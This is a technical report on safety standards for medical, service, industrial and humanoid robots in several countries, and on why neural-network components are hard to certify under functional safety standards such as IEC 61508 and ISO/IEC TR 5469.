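A robot meant to diagnose, treat or monitor patients counts as medical electrical equipment. *Robotics Utilization for Healthcare Digitization in Global COVID-19 Management* identifies IEC 80601-2-77 as the standard for surgical robots and IEC 80601-2-78 as the standard for rehabilitation robots. The surgical standard uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment", which suits machines whose instruments a surgeon moves from a console. The rehabilitation standard also covers robots that assess patients or compensate for a disability. Developers may also need machinery standards. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), for instance, cites ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 alongside the rehabilitation standard.

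Both medical standards set requirements for basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety means the equipment does not injure anyone through physical hazards such as electric shock or crushing. Essential performance means the clinical functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. For example, a rehabilitation robot that stops supporting a patient mid-step may let the patient fall.

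The IEC covers autonomy in a separate technical report, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC TR 60601-4-1, 2017). The report describes equipment by its "degree of autonomy" instead of classing it as autonomous or not. For example, one system might propose a path for a biopsy needle, another might follow the path once the doctor has approved it, and a third might change the path on its own as the patient breathes. Each successive system gives the doctor fewer chances to catch a mistake. The report guides manufacturers through risk management and usability engineering for such systems, including checking whether the doctor could notice a problem and take over in time.

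An annex gives example methods for classifying the degree of autonomy. IEC wrote the report partly for people drafting future standards, and BSI's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), the British edition, rules out using the report as the basis for a test procedure. The degree of autonomy also does not show how a robot's behaviour was produced. A needle robot with hand-written rules could have the same degree as one with a neural network, although the evidence for their safety would be very different.

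### A hospital delivery robot with learned navigation

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry meals and linen from the basement to the wards. A neural network chooses the robot's path and speed from camera images. A laser scanner that uses no machine learning stops the robot when something comes too close.

If the robot stayed in a supply tunnel closed to the public, ISO 3691-4 would be the natural choice. On the wards it meets patients and visitors, so ISO 13482 is more suitable. A robot that brings patients their meals fits the 2014 definition of a mobile servant robot. One that only moves linen between storerooms fits less well, because it does little to directly improve anyone's quality of life. The revision would remove this doubt by including professional robots. The 2024 draft also applies to a robot with several uses if any of them is within its scope.

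If the robot dispenses medication to patients, medical standards may apply as well as machinery standards. ISO discusses a similar robot, which serves food and also dispenses medication, and concludes that the manufacturer should consider both. Anyone who later adds the medical task through software, beyond the limits the manufacturer set, has to carry out a new risk assessment.

ISO 13482 addresses several hazards on the way to the ward. Its requirements for speed control and sensing apply when a patient steps in front of the robot. A staircase is a travel-surface hazard, and a simple downward-facing sensor can stop the robot at the edge regardless of the network's output. The clause on localisation and navigation is relevant if the robot takes a wrong turn into a room with an MRI scanner, whose magnet could pull a steel robot towards the patient. The 2024 draft adds requirements for robots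 boarding lifts.

Other decisions are harder to check. The network has to choose whether to overtake a patient on crutches or wait, how closely to pass a drip stand, and where to stop when the corridor is full. If the robot blocks a door that the resuscitation team needs, someone may die even though the robot is still and touching nobody. The clause on incorrect decisions covers such cases in principle, but the manufacturer has to work out which choices are wrong, how often the robot may make them, and how to test that it stays within that limit.

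The manufacturer has to rely largely on tests of the network, and good results in one hospital are weaker evidence of how it will perform in another with different lighting, floors and beds. Leaving fewer decisions to the network may be easier. The manufacturer could mark permitted waiting places on the robot's map, forbid overtaking on the wards and have ordinary software enforce both rules.

### The standards side by side

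| Robot type | Standard | Status | Treatment of autonomy and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care robots | ISO 13482:2014 | Published; revision under way | Clause on incorrect autonomous decisions; none on learning |
| Service robots in general | ISO/FDIS 13482 | Final draft, in approval in June 2026 | 2024 draft keeps a clause on autonomous decisions; none on learning |
| Driverless industrial trucks | ISO 3691-4:2023 | Published | Relies on person detection, brakes and a prepared zone; scope does not mention learning |
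| Surgical robots | IEC 80601-2-77 | Published | Basic safety and essential performance; separate IEC report gives guidance on autonomy |
| Rehabilitation robots | IEC 80601-2-78 | Published 2019 | Same approach as for surgical robots |
| Medical equipment with some autonomy | IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Technical Report, 2017 | Example methods for classifying autonomy; no binding requirements |

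## How do the United States, China and other countries set their own standards?

A country that wants a robot safety standard can adopt an international one or write its own. Adopting one saves work and lets a manufacturer sell the same robot in many markets, but the national standard then has the same gaps as the international one. A country that adopts ISO 10218 unchanged, for example, gets a standard with no requirements on machine learning. Writing a national standard takes longer, but it can cover robots that ISO has not dealt with yet. The United States does both, while China is writing its own standards for humanoid robots.

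### ISO 10218 in the United States and Canada

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the North American robot industry's trade body, writes the main US robot standards, and ANSI approves them as national standards. The standard for industrial robots, R15.06-2025, reproduces both parts of ISO 10218 in full. A3 had sent people to the ISO group that drafted the two parts, so American experts helped shape the text before the US adopted it.

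ISO 10218 has no part for the factory that uses the robot. American and Canadian experts therefore wrote a third part of the US standard, R15.06, for users, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. It is only about 29 pages long, based on ANSI's page counts. The user's duties matter more when a learned model controls the arm, because the factory may later change the boxes the arm handles, the lighting or the written instruction given to the model, and any of these can change how the arm moves.

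Canada adopted ISO 10218 with changes. CSA Group's *Industrial robots, robot applications, and robot cells* (2026), known as Z434, contains both ISO parts "with Canadian deviations". It has a new title because the changes affect the scope. *New CSA Z434 Robot Standard*, a briefing from the Ontario safety association WSPS, also describes a third part for users.

### Standards the United States wrote itself

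ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of a robot arm on a moving base, so A3 wrote a separate series, R15.08, for industrial mobile robots. These robots find their own way around a factory or warehouse and may carry an arm. According to ANSI, the first part of the series sets requirements for the robot, the second for a particular application or a whole fleet, and the third for the user.

Under Part 1, A3's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020), the manufacturer documents a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risk is acceptable. Part 3, A3's *American National Standard for Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), covers how the user manages changes to the application and to the "current operating environment". If the manufacturer specified level floors and a warehouse later adds a ramp, the current environment no longer matches the specified one, so the warehouse has to reassess the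 risk.

The same comparison could help with learned navigation. A manufacturer could specify the lighting and floor surfaces it used to train and test the robot, and the user could check whether either had changed. But A3 reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 without technical changes, so the text still dates from 2020, before the first vision-language-action models.

The US and Canada share a standard for robots used among the public. It comes from UL, a safety organisation that also tests products. *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), or UL 3300, covers commercial service robots that operate around untrained people. It excludes industrial robots, robots that treat or move patients, and products with their own standards, such as robot vacuum cleaners and toys. The hospital delivery robot could fall under UL 3300 when it brings meals to the wards. If it stayed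 in a supply tunnel closed to the public, R15.08 would suit it better.

UL 3300 requires a robot to cause no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* describes safeguards that cover the robot's movement, its handling of objects and the kinds of people who use it. The scope of UL 3300 does not mention AI or learning, but UL addresses machine learning in UL 4600, a separate standard for fully autonomous products.

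### How OSHA uses standards it did not write

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the US. It calls its binding rules "standards" and has none specifically for robots. OSHA's *Robotics* page lists R15.06 and ISO 10218 as guidance, with a note that they are not OSHA regulations.

For robots, OSHA relies on rules for machines in general. The machine guarding rule requires employers to keep workers away from dangerous moving parts. The lockout rule requires them to cut off a machine's energy and lock the switch before anyone services it. In the 2021 fiscal year, OSHA cited employers 1,878 times under the lockout rule and 1,279 times under the machine guarding rule, according to *An OSHA View on Robot Safety*, a presentation by two OSHA staff members (Price and Marcinko, 2022).

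OSHA counts clearing a jam as servicing, so the worker who frees jammed boxes from the palletising arm would normally have to lock out the arm first. A protective stop from the laser scanner doesn't count as lockout, because it acts through the control circuit and doesn't physically isolate the power.

Minor servicing during normal production is exempt if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer shows that another measure protects the worker effectively. Clearing jams a few times a shift might qualify. The scanner and the stop would then need what OSHA calls "control reliability", which designers usually achieve with redundant channels and monitoring. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sometimes accepts a single channel with self-tests, so an employer with such a design may have to explain to an inspector why it is reliable enough. The same requirements apply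 whether a learned model or a written program moves the arm.

For hazards that no specific rule covers, US law has a general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Voluntary standards carry some weight under this clause, because OSHA guidance quoted by Abrams (2016) accepts an industry standard as possible evidence that a hazard is recognised and that a feasible remedy exists. If R15.06 describes both the hazard and a remedy, an employer can hardly argue that the hazard was unknown. OSHA has a weaker case when the hazard comes from learned behaviour, because R15.06 has no requirement on it that OSHA could cite.

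OSHA has seldom used this power for robots. Price and Marcinko count two general duty citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to industry standards for robots, each issued after a worker died. One worker was in the path of an automated machine, and a robot pinned the other against a guardrail. Inspectors usually come after an injury or a complaint, and their knowledge of robot standards varies.

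OSHA's technical manual has a chapter to help inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, which ends with 22 points to review. Inspectors obtain the risk assessment, find out whether the integrator acted on it, and check that the software's design and testing followed the ISO standards. The chapter mentions that AI can let a robot adjust its own programming in response to its sensors, and that this may bring new hazards, but none of the 22 points concerns AI. The chapter still refers to the 2012 edition of R15.06, which the 2025 edition replaced.

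The chapter treats a robot's movement as predictable if the workpieces and surroundings stay the same. That assumption works for an arm with a fixed program, but less well for one with learned control.

OSHA has one route for checking a product before workers use it, which is to recognise private laboratories that may certify certain equipment for workplaces. On 31 December 2025, OSHA added UL 3300 to the standards these laboratories may use and authorised UL's testing company to certify robots to it, according to PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up*.

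### China's plan for humanoid robots

The planned ISO 25785-1 covers any robot that has to keep balancing, and ISO does not treat humanoids as a separate category. China is building a whole set of standards around humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", a term for AI in a physical body that can sense, learn and act. A research report from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (周, 蔡 and colleagues, 2026), also applies the term to factory robots.

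The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set up a technical committee for these robots in December 2025. On 28 February 2026 the committee released a national standard system, to which more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users had contributed, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). It has six parts:

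- **Common foundations:** general standards that guide the others.
- **Brain-like and intelligent computing:** data from collection to disposal, and the training and deployment of models.
- **Limbs and components:** arms, legs, hands, sensors and motors.
- **Complete machines and systems:** how the hardware and software work together.
- **Applications:** development, operation and maintenance for particular uses.
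- **Safety and ethics:** requirements for every stage of a robot's life.

The part on computing has no counterpart in ISO 10218 or ISO 13482. Good standards from the committee could address the source of many failures in learned components, such as a training set with no pictures of people crouching. But the system is a plan for standards, so a manufacturer cannot yet test a robot or a data set against it. 夏 and 胡 (2026), in *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布*, describe it as a top-level design, which the committee released along with a list of priority projects.

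In August 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft guideline for a national standard system for humanoid robots. MIIT aims to have at least 100 key standards by 2028, and to get more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists proposed subjects such as capability testing, safety governance and social-impact assessment. The comment period ended on 23 September, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

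The draft also calls for a common way to identify individual robots. A platform that gives each humanoid a lifelong identity had already opened in Beijing in June, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Such an identity could help investigators trace a faulty robot to its manufacturer after an accident.

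### The first Chinese standards with testable limits

China's market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoid robots, as 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reported in October. They take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth specifies a simulation platform for testing. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes the six as recommended standards, which companies may choose to follow, unlike China's mandatory standards.

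These standards contain numbers that a laboratory can check. The figures in the table come from 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), a newspaper interview with E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control.

| What a tester measures | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s (suggested) |
| Updates on the robot's own joints and posture | at least 200 per second |
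| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | at most 20 milliseconds |
| Success at grasping rigid objects with one arm | at least 90% |
| Success at grasping soft or fragile objects | at least 85% |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | at least 95% |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on flat ground | at least 1 m/s |

Only the first figure, the maximum walking speed of 0.5 metres per second, is directly a safety limit. The newspaper calls it a red line, but it is a suggested maximum in a voluntary standard. It is twice the 250 millimetres per second that ISO 10218 uses as reduced speed for industrial arms. With the same reaction time, braking and allowances as in the earlier example, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would need about 0.79 metres of separation from a person. A walking robot may need more, because it might have to take another step to stop without falling.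 A limit on walking speed also doesn't limit how fast the robot moves its arms.

Most of the other figures describe how well the robot works. A tester can apply them to a learned component by counting successes and failures, without understanding how the model reached its answer. But 95% accuracy is far too low for a safety function. A robot that made one judgement a minute at that accuracy would get three an hour wrong. At performance level d, a safety function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The two figures measure different things, since most wrong judgements would hurt nobody, but a manufacturer couldn't use the accuracy figure as evidence that the robot meets the failure limit.

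E Lei presents the figures as a minimum for the industry and a way to compare products. Until now, companies that advertised how many parcels a robot could sort in an hour measured this rate differently. For the standard on decision-making and planning, the drafters did not adopt an international text because they found no comparable foreign standard.

### Mandatory standards in preparation

China's binding requirements for humanoids are at a much earlier stage. In August an official of the technical committee told 杨 (2026) that research on several mandatory standards had begun. The committee wants the standards to cover a robot's whole life, including its training. It also plans an accident database and safety conditions for entering the market.

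On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards (工业和信息化部, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Its notice asks for comments by 9 December on whether to start work on them. Two of the nine would cover electrical and mechanical safety.

A third would cover ethical design. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that it would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and to get the user's consent before intimate physical contact. It would also forbid designs that encourage emotional dependence, and require a single control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. These rules would limit what a robot may do, regardless of how its developers produced the behaviour. A learned conversational model would be harder to check against them than a fixed script, because testers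 can try only a sample of the model's possible conversations.

### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain

Japan has paid particular attention to the organisation that runs the robots. In 2019 it published JIS Y 1001, a standard for managing the safety of services that use robots, which became the basis for the international standard ISO 31101. Taiwan proposed a national standard on the same subject in January 2026, in BSMI's standards gazette, *標準公報* (2026). For the hospital delivery robot, such a standard covers how the hospital trains staff and how it records and responds to near misses. This is useful for learned navigation because some of its mistakes will appear only after the robot has spent months on the wards.

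South Korea changed its law in 2023 to let delivery robots use pavements once they pass an operating safety certification. Testers can assess a robot's behaviour outdoors whether its navigation is programmed or learned.

Britain's BS 8611, which BSI first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a voluntary guide to ethical hazards. These include deception, loss of privacy, excessive dependence on a robot, and learning systems that go beyond their intended role. Designers who follow the guide identify these hazards and reduce the risk, much as they would with a crushing hazard. The guide has no pass mark for a learned component. China's planned standard on ethical design would create obligations to address some of the same concerns.

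### What each country examines

| Standard or plan | Force | Main thing examined | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US R15.06 | Voluntary; OSHA may use it as evidence | Robot, installation and use | No specific requirements in the ISO parts |
| US R15.08 | Voluntary | Mobile robot, application and use | Part 1 unchanged since 2020 |
| US and Canada UL 3300 | Voluntary; laboratories can certify to it | Robot as a product | Not mentioned in the scope |
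| Canada Z434 | Voluntary unless a law refers to it | Robot, installation and use | No specific requirements in the original ISO text |
| China's six national standards | Recommended, from April 2027 | Robot's abilities | Performance targets that can apply to learned components |
| China's standard system | Plan | Robot, application, data and model | A whole part on data, training and deployment |
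| China's nine proposed standards | Mandatory if adopted | Include electrical and mechanical safety and ethical design | Ethics project covers algorithms |
| Japan JIS Y 1001 | Voluntary | Operator's safety management | Applies whatever controls the robot |
| Britain BS 8611 | Guidance | Designer's treatment of ethical hazards | Names learning systems as a source of hazards |

Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* describes China as certifying the robot's intelligence and North America as certifying the workplace. In this account, China gives each humanoid a grade from Lv1 to Lv5 that stays with it wherever it works, while an American integrator has to assess every new application.

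American standards cover both the robot and its application. Part 1 of R15.06 and Part 1 of R15.08 set requirements for the robot itself, and a laboratory can certify a robot as a product under UL 3300. Under R15.06, only an application can be collaborative, so the same arm may need a new assessment when it gets a new task. OSHA inspects some workplaces, usually after something has gone wrong, but does not certify them.

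China does not appear to have an official five-level certificate for robots' abilities yet. Xinhua's account of the February standards system mentions neither certification nor five levels. In August MIIT was still proposing to standardise the method for grading a robot's abilities, which would make little sense if manufacturers already had such a certificate. Tang (2026) reports in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* that China also plans separate technical requirements for robots in electrical substations and home appliance factories.

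China's first six standards mostly measure what a humanoid can do, while R15.06 is mainly meant to prevent injury, whatever the robot does. A robot that grasps nine boxes out of ten meets the Chinese target, but it could injure someone by dropping the tenth. An American integrator who buys a humanoid with good Chinese test results therefore still has to assess the risks of the application.

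## Why do learned components not fit the rules for safety software?

When a robot standard requires performance level d, the designer finds the rules for safety software in ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 or IEC 61508. Those rules suit the laser scanner at the palletising arm, because an engineer wrote down when it should trigger a stop. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that detects people, it has to show that the network meets level d.

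### How engineers justify safety software

Software faults are systematic, so the evidence for safety software comes mainly from how engineers specified, wrote and checked it.

Engineers begin with a software safety requirements specification, which lists everything the software must do. For the arm, it might require the controller to command a stop within 50 milliseconds once the scanner reports an object inside the line. It might also require a stop if the scanner's signal disappears. The engineers then divide the software into modules, specify each module and write the code. In a university course text on functional safety, Lundteigen draws this process as a V, with design running down the left side from general requirements to code and testing running up the right side from single modules to the complete system.

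Reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace each piece of code back to a requirement. This shows them which requirements have no test, and which code has no requirement and so may do something nobody specified. If the factory later moves the scanner's line outwards, an engineer works out which modules the change affects and retests them.

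IEC 61508 highly recommends checking the code for error-prone language features at SIL 3 and 4, but makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. An assessor then examines the records. The CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a 74-page checklist for this work, covers every stage from the requirements to later modifications.

### The missing specification

For the camera, the process fails at the specification. The manufacturer can write the top requirement, which is to detect every person who enters the area. With ordinary software, engineers would divide this into smaller requirements until each was simple enough to program. Nobody can divide up what a person looks like in a picture this way, so the training data replaces the detailed specification.

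The later steps are then hard to carry out, because a reviewer who inspects the network finds a huge collection of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "detect someone lying down". *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) attributes the difficulty to induction, since the network generalises from a finite set of examples. It concludes that this kind of development cannot directly meet the functional safety standards.

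An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the Technical Report on AI and functional safety, goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row. In the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, most techniques still apply, including black-box testing, failure analysis and control of changes. Coding standards suit the software libraries that run a network, but are "very difficult" to apply to the trained model. A manufacturer could therefore have excellent records for the libraries and still have little evidence that the camera detects people.

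The annex also counts requirements tracing as applicable, but this is true only at a coarse level, since an engineer can trace "detect people" to the network as a whole but not to any part of it. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) finds a related gap in current work on testing machine learning, none of which defines a chain that a computer could check from a requirement, through a measurement, to a test result.

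### Five problems with verification

Verification means checking that a product meets its specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists five reasons why this is hard for machine learning, the first being that no specification is written in advance. Suppose a worker carrying a large box walks up to the arm, and the box hides everything above the worker's knees. If the developers never thought of this case, the network's response depends on what the training pictures contained. A tester who finds that the network misses the worker has no detailed requirement to compare the result with and no line of code to correct.

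The network's behaviour also can't be separated into parts. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks so that they don't interfere, and test each one separately. If the network misses kneeling workers, the developers may add pictures of them and retrain it. Retraining changes numbers that the network also uses to detect everyone else. It might now detect kneeling workers but miss some who stand behind a pallet, so the developers have to repeat the old tests as well.

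Test coverage is the third problem. For ordinary code, testers can measure what share of the branches their tests have run, and each branch usually corresponds to some case in the specification. A neural network typically has no such branches, so a single picture may run nearly all of its code without testing much of its behaviour. Testing every input is also impossible. The number of possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits.

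Some networks avoid this problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method for networks with a limited set of allowed inputs. A computer tries every input, compares the output with a formal definition of the right answer, and corrects the remaining errors. This might suit a robot function that uses two or three measured values, but not one that uses camera images.

The fourth problem is that a network's output is hard to predict, even though the same input always gives the same output. If the scanner's program stops the arm for an object at 1.1 metres and at 1.2 metres, an engineer can confirm from the code that it will also stop the arm at 1.15 metres. The engineer has no such assurance with a network, which may detect a worker in one image and miss the same worker in the next, when the worker has stood still and electronic noise has changed only a few pixels.

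Finally, conditions change after the tests. The input may change, as when low winter sun shines into the hall or a technician fits a different model of camera. The right answer may also change for the same input. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to determine how close an operator may safely come. If the factory speeds up the machine, the same measured distance may no longer be safe, but the model will still classify it as safe.

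### What IEC 61508 advised in 2010

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, dates from 2010. Its Table A.2 lists techniques for designing software architecture, and row 5 is "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Braband and Schäbe report in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that IEC marks this technique as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the table makes no recommendation for or against it. Lundteigen explains that a designer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it.

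Specialists disagree about how much the row covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats it as advice against any AI at SIL 2 or above. Lundteigen goes further and concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the test body TÜV Rheinland, read the row more narrowly, as referring to software that uses AI to respond to a fault in the control system itself. On this reading, the row would not apply to a network that detects people, because that is the network's normal job.

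The narrow reading fits the text better, because the row names fault correction and part 7 of the standard describes AI as an efficient aid for forecasting and correcting faults. But this reading doesn't help the camera's manufacturer much. IEC's reasons for the advice include correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. Any software in a safety function should have these properties, and all of them are hard to achieve with the network.

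The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, accepts that AI methods differ greatly from those conventional standards recommend. It says designers should therefore use other safety arguments that still satisfy the standards' principles. The IEC has been reviewing the row for the third edition of IEC 61508, which is expected in 2027 according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

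### Machine learning within set limits

ISO's first document on machine learning in machinery, the six-page Technical Report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), avoided the problem by excluding safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. The report covers machine learning that acts within limits set by the manufacturer, and excludes applications designed to go beyond their limits with unpredictable effects.

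Some of its examples have no effect on safety. In one, a laser cutting machine learns how best to use 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups to push finished parts out of a metal sheet. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so a bad choice by the machine can jam a part but can't injure anyone.

In the example that does affect safety, a driverless truck chooses its own route and speed among people. Compared with a truck on a fixed, separated route, it may drive faster, turn suddenly or enter places without enough room. ISO's remedies are to keep the truck's movements within a boundary, limit its speed, and use sensors that detect people and slow or stop the truck.

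ISO concludes that the ordinary risk assessment in ISO 12100 can completely address the risks of AI, provided that the manufacturer sets such limits. This is reasonable for learned control, but it depends on sensors, and ISO/TR 22100-5 doesn't cover sensors that use AI, such as a truck's neural network for detecting people.

### How many hours without a failure

A manufacturer who can't justify the network from its design might instead try to justify it by running the camera for a long time and counting dangerous failures.

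Suppose failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below the level d limit of one in a million hours, the manufacturer needs a test so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−T/1,000,000) = 0.05, so T = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 million hours

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. The table applies the 95% calculation to the upper limit of each performance level.

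| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, non-stop | 1,000 robots, non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years | 42 days |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

A single dangerous failure during the test raises the test hours required for level d from 3 million to about 4.7 million. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, some engineers would not accept the longer test either, and think the manufacturer should correct any systematic fault and start counting again.

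IEC's own table is stricter. It requires 30 million hours at SIL 2, the level that corresponds to performance level d, because it uses the lower end of the SIL 2 range of failure rates instead of the upper end. Analog Devices suggests this is because the component under test is only one part of the safety function and should account for only a tenth of the permitted failures.

With a fleet of 1,000 robots, 3 million hours looks achievable, but the calculation holds only if the inputs in future use follow the same distribution as those in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a "similar" distribution is not enough, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. If one rare combination of inputs switches this mode on, the software stops performing its safety function, and tests that never included that combination would not reveal the problem.

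For the camera, the condition means the same lighting, clothing, boxes and camera positions, and people entering the area just as often. Hours with nobody nearby are no evidence that the camera detects people. If a worker enters three times in every eight hours, 3 million hours contain about 1.1 million entries, and the camera must have detected the worker every time.

The test must also catch every failure. If the network misses a worker who stays clear of the arm, the robot keeps running and nobody reports a problem, so the failure may go unrecorded. A second, independent sensor would have to detect such cases. The failure rate must stay constant too, but drift makes that doubtful.

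Moving the robots to another site can therefore invalidate the result. A thousand robots in one bright warehouse may collect their 3 million hours in 125 days without ever working in a dim corner like the one in the next customer's warehouse. Changing the model can also invalidate the result, because a retrained network may make mistakes that the old one didn't. Ordinary software has this problem too, and Lundteigen warns that upgrades can invalidate field data. But developers may want to retrain a network every few months, and the count of hours would then restart each time.

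Braband and Schäbe also consider so many failure-free hours hard to collect in practice. They would instead have assessors analyse the network's mathematical model, and would set aside part of the permitted failure rate for the network's mistakes. These mistakes are systematic, since the network always fails on the same image, so the rate would describe how often such images occur at a particular site. It would therefore still depend on the site.

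### How ordinary software compares

Ordinary safety software seldom passes such a test either. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for the safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. They know of very few cases where a developer has done so.

Careful engineers also leave faults in their software. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that the software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

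This weakens the case for holding networks to a standard that other software doesn't meet. But engineers who find such a fault in ordinary code can usually trace it, correct it and check which other modules the correction affects. Network developers have less of this evidence, so they depend more on test results. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial.

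A manufacturer can supplement operating hours with simulations and near misses. A simulator can test the network on thousands of workers stumbling towards the arm, without endangering anyone and with each person's exact position known. Near misses, such as when the camera detects a worker late but the arm still stops in time, are useful because they should be more common than injuries. Neither kind of evidence can simply be added to the 3 million hours, because the manufacturer needs evidence that the simulated images resemble real ones and that late detections reveal the same weaknesses as complete misses.

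The strongest argument for the camera is that a conventional detector may protect people less well. Despite the doubts about AI, Lundteigen observes that a perfectly reliable device is not safe if it doesn't suit its purpose, and that a trained system may cover more situations. For example, a scanner whose beam runs just above the floor can't detect a worker who leans over the line from outside. Suppose this happens in one of every 10,000 entries. With three entries every eight hours, the scanner would miss someone about once in three years of non-stop operation, even if its hardware met level d.

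The problem is larger for mobile robots, which often depend on machine learning to understand their surroundings. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that standards limit the safety concepts available for these robots because they do not consider machine learning for safety functions.

The factory could keep the scanner at the pallet and let the camera trigger extra stops, for instance when a worker leans over the line. If no conventional sensor can do the basic job, the manufacturer doesn't have this option and needs evidence that the network itself is safe.

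## How do functional safety standards now classify machine learning?

To justify using a neural network in a safety function, a manufacturer has to know which existing rules still work for the network and what should replace the others. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, proposes a way to decide this. Engineers give each machine learning component a usage level and a technology class. The usage level, from A to D, describes how directly the component can affect a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far engineers can show that the component meets functional safety requirements. These classes are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218.

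TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so nobody has to follow it, and ISO and IEC offer the grading only as an example. The report may still matter in a dispute. Ladkin points out that courts take even purely informative IEC documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

The grades don't change how reliable a safety function must be. A protective stop that must meet performance level d when it uses a laser scanner must also meet it when it uses a neural network.

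### Usage levels in a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot has an arm on a wheeled base. It drives to a shelf and picks up an item using a grasping policy, a machine learning component that works out the arm's movements from camera pictures. Several other networks help run or design the robot, and each has its own usage level.

Level A is for components inside the safety-related system. A network that detects people in camera images and triggers a protective stop is level A1, because it can make the safety function's decision automatically. A network that checks the cameras for faults, such as a dirty lens, is level A2 if it only diagnoses the fault and cannot make that decision. The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards adds that this rating may change with the importance of the diagnosis. A missed fault is serious if the manufacturer relies on the second network to catch faults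 that would stop the first network from detecting people, but not if the second network only reminds staff to clean the lens more often than necessary.

Level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing the safety system. It is B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, and B2 if not. A network that proposes how close a person may come before the robot stops would probably be B1, since the finished robot stops automatically at that distance. One that sorts test pictures for the engineers would probably be B2. Both definitions give "an offline support tool" as their example, so the boundary is not very clear.

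Level C is for components outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act. Level D is for components that have no effect on it, because they are sufficiently separate and their behaviour is controlled.

The grasping policy could have level C or D, depending on how the robot protects people. If the base parks at a shelf and a scanner stops the arm whenever someone crosses a fixed line, the policy can have level D, because people cross the line equally often whatever the arm is doing. If the robot instead uses speed and separation monitoring, which stops the arm when the arm and a person get too close, a policy that often swings the arm towards the aisle has level C, because it will trigger many more stops.

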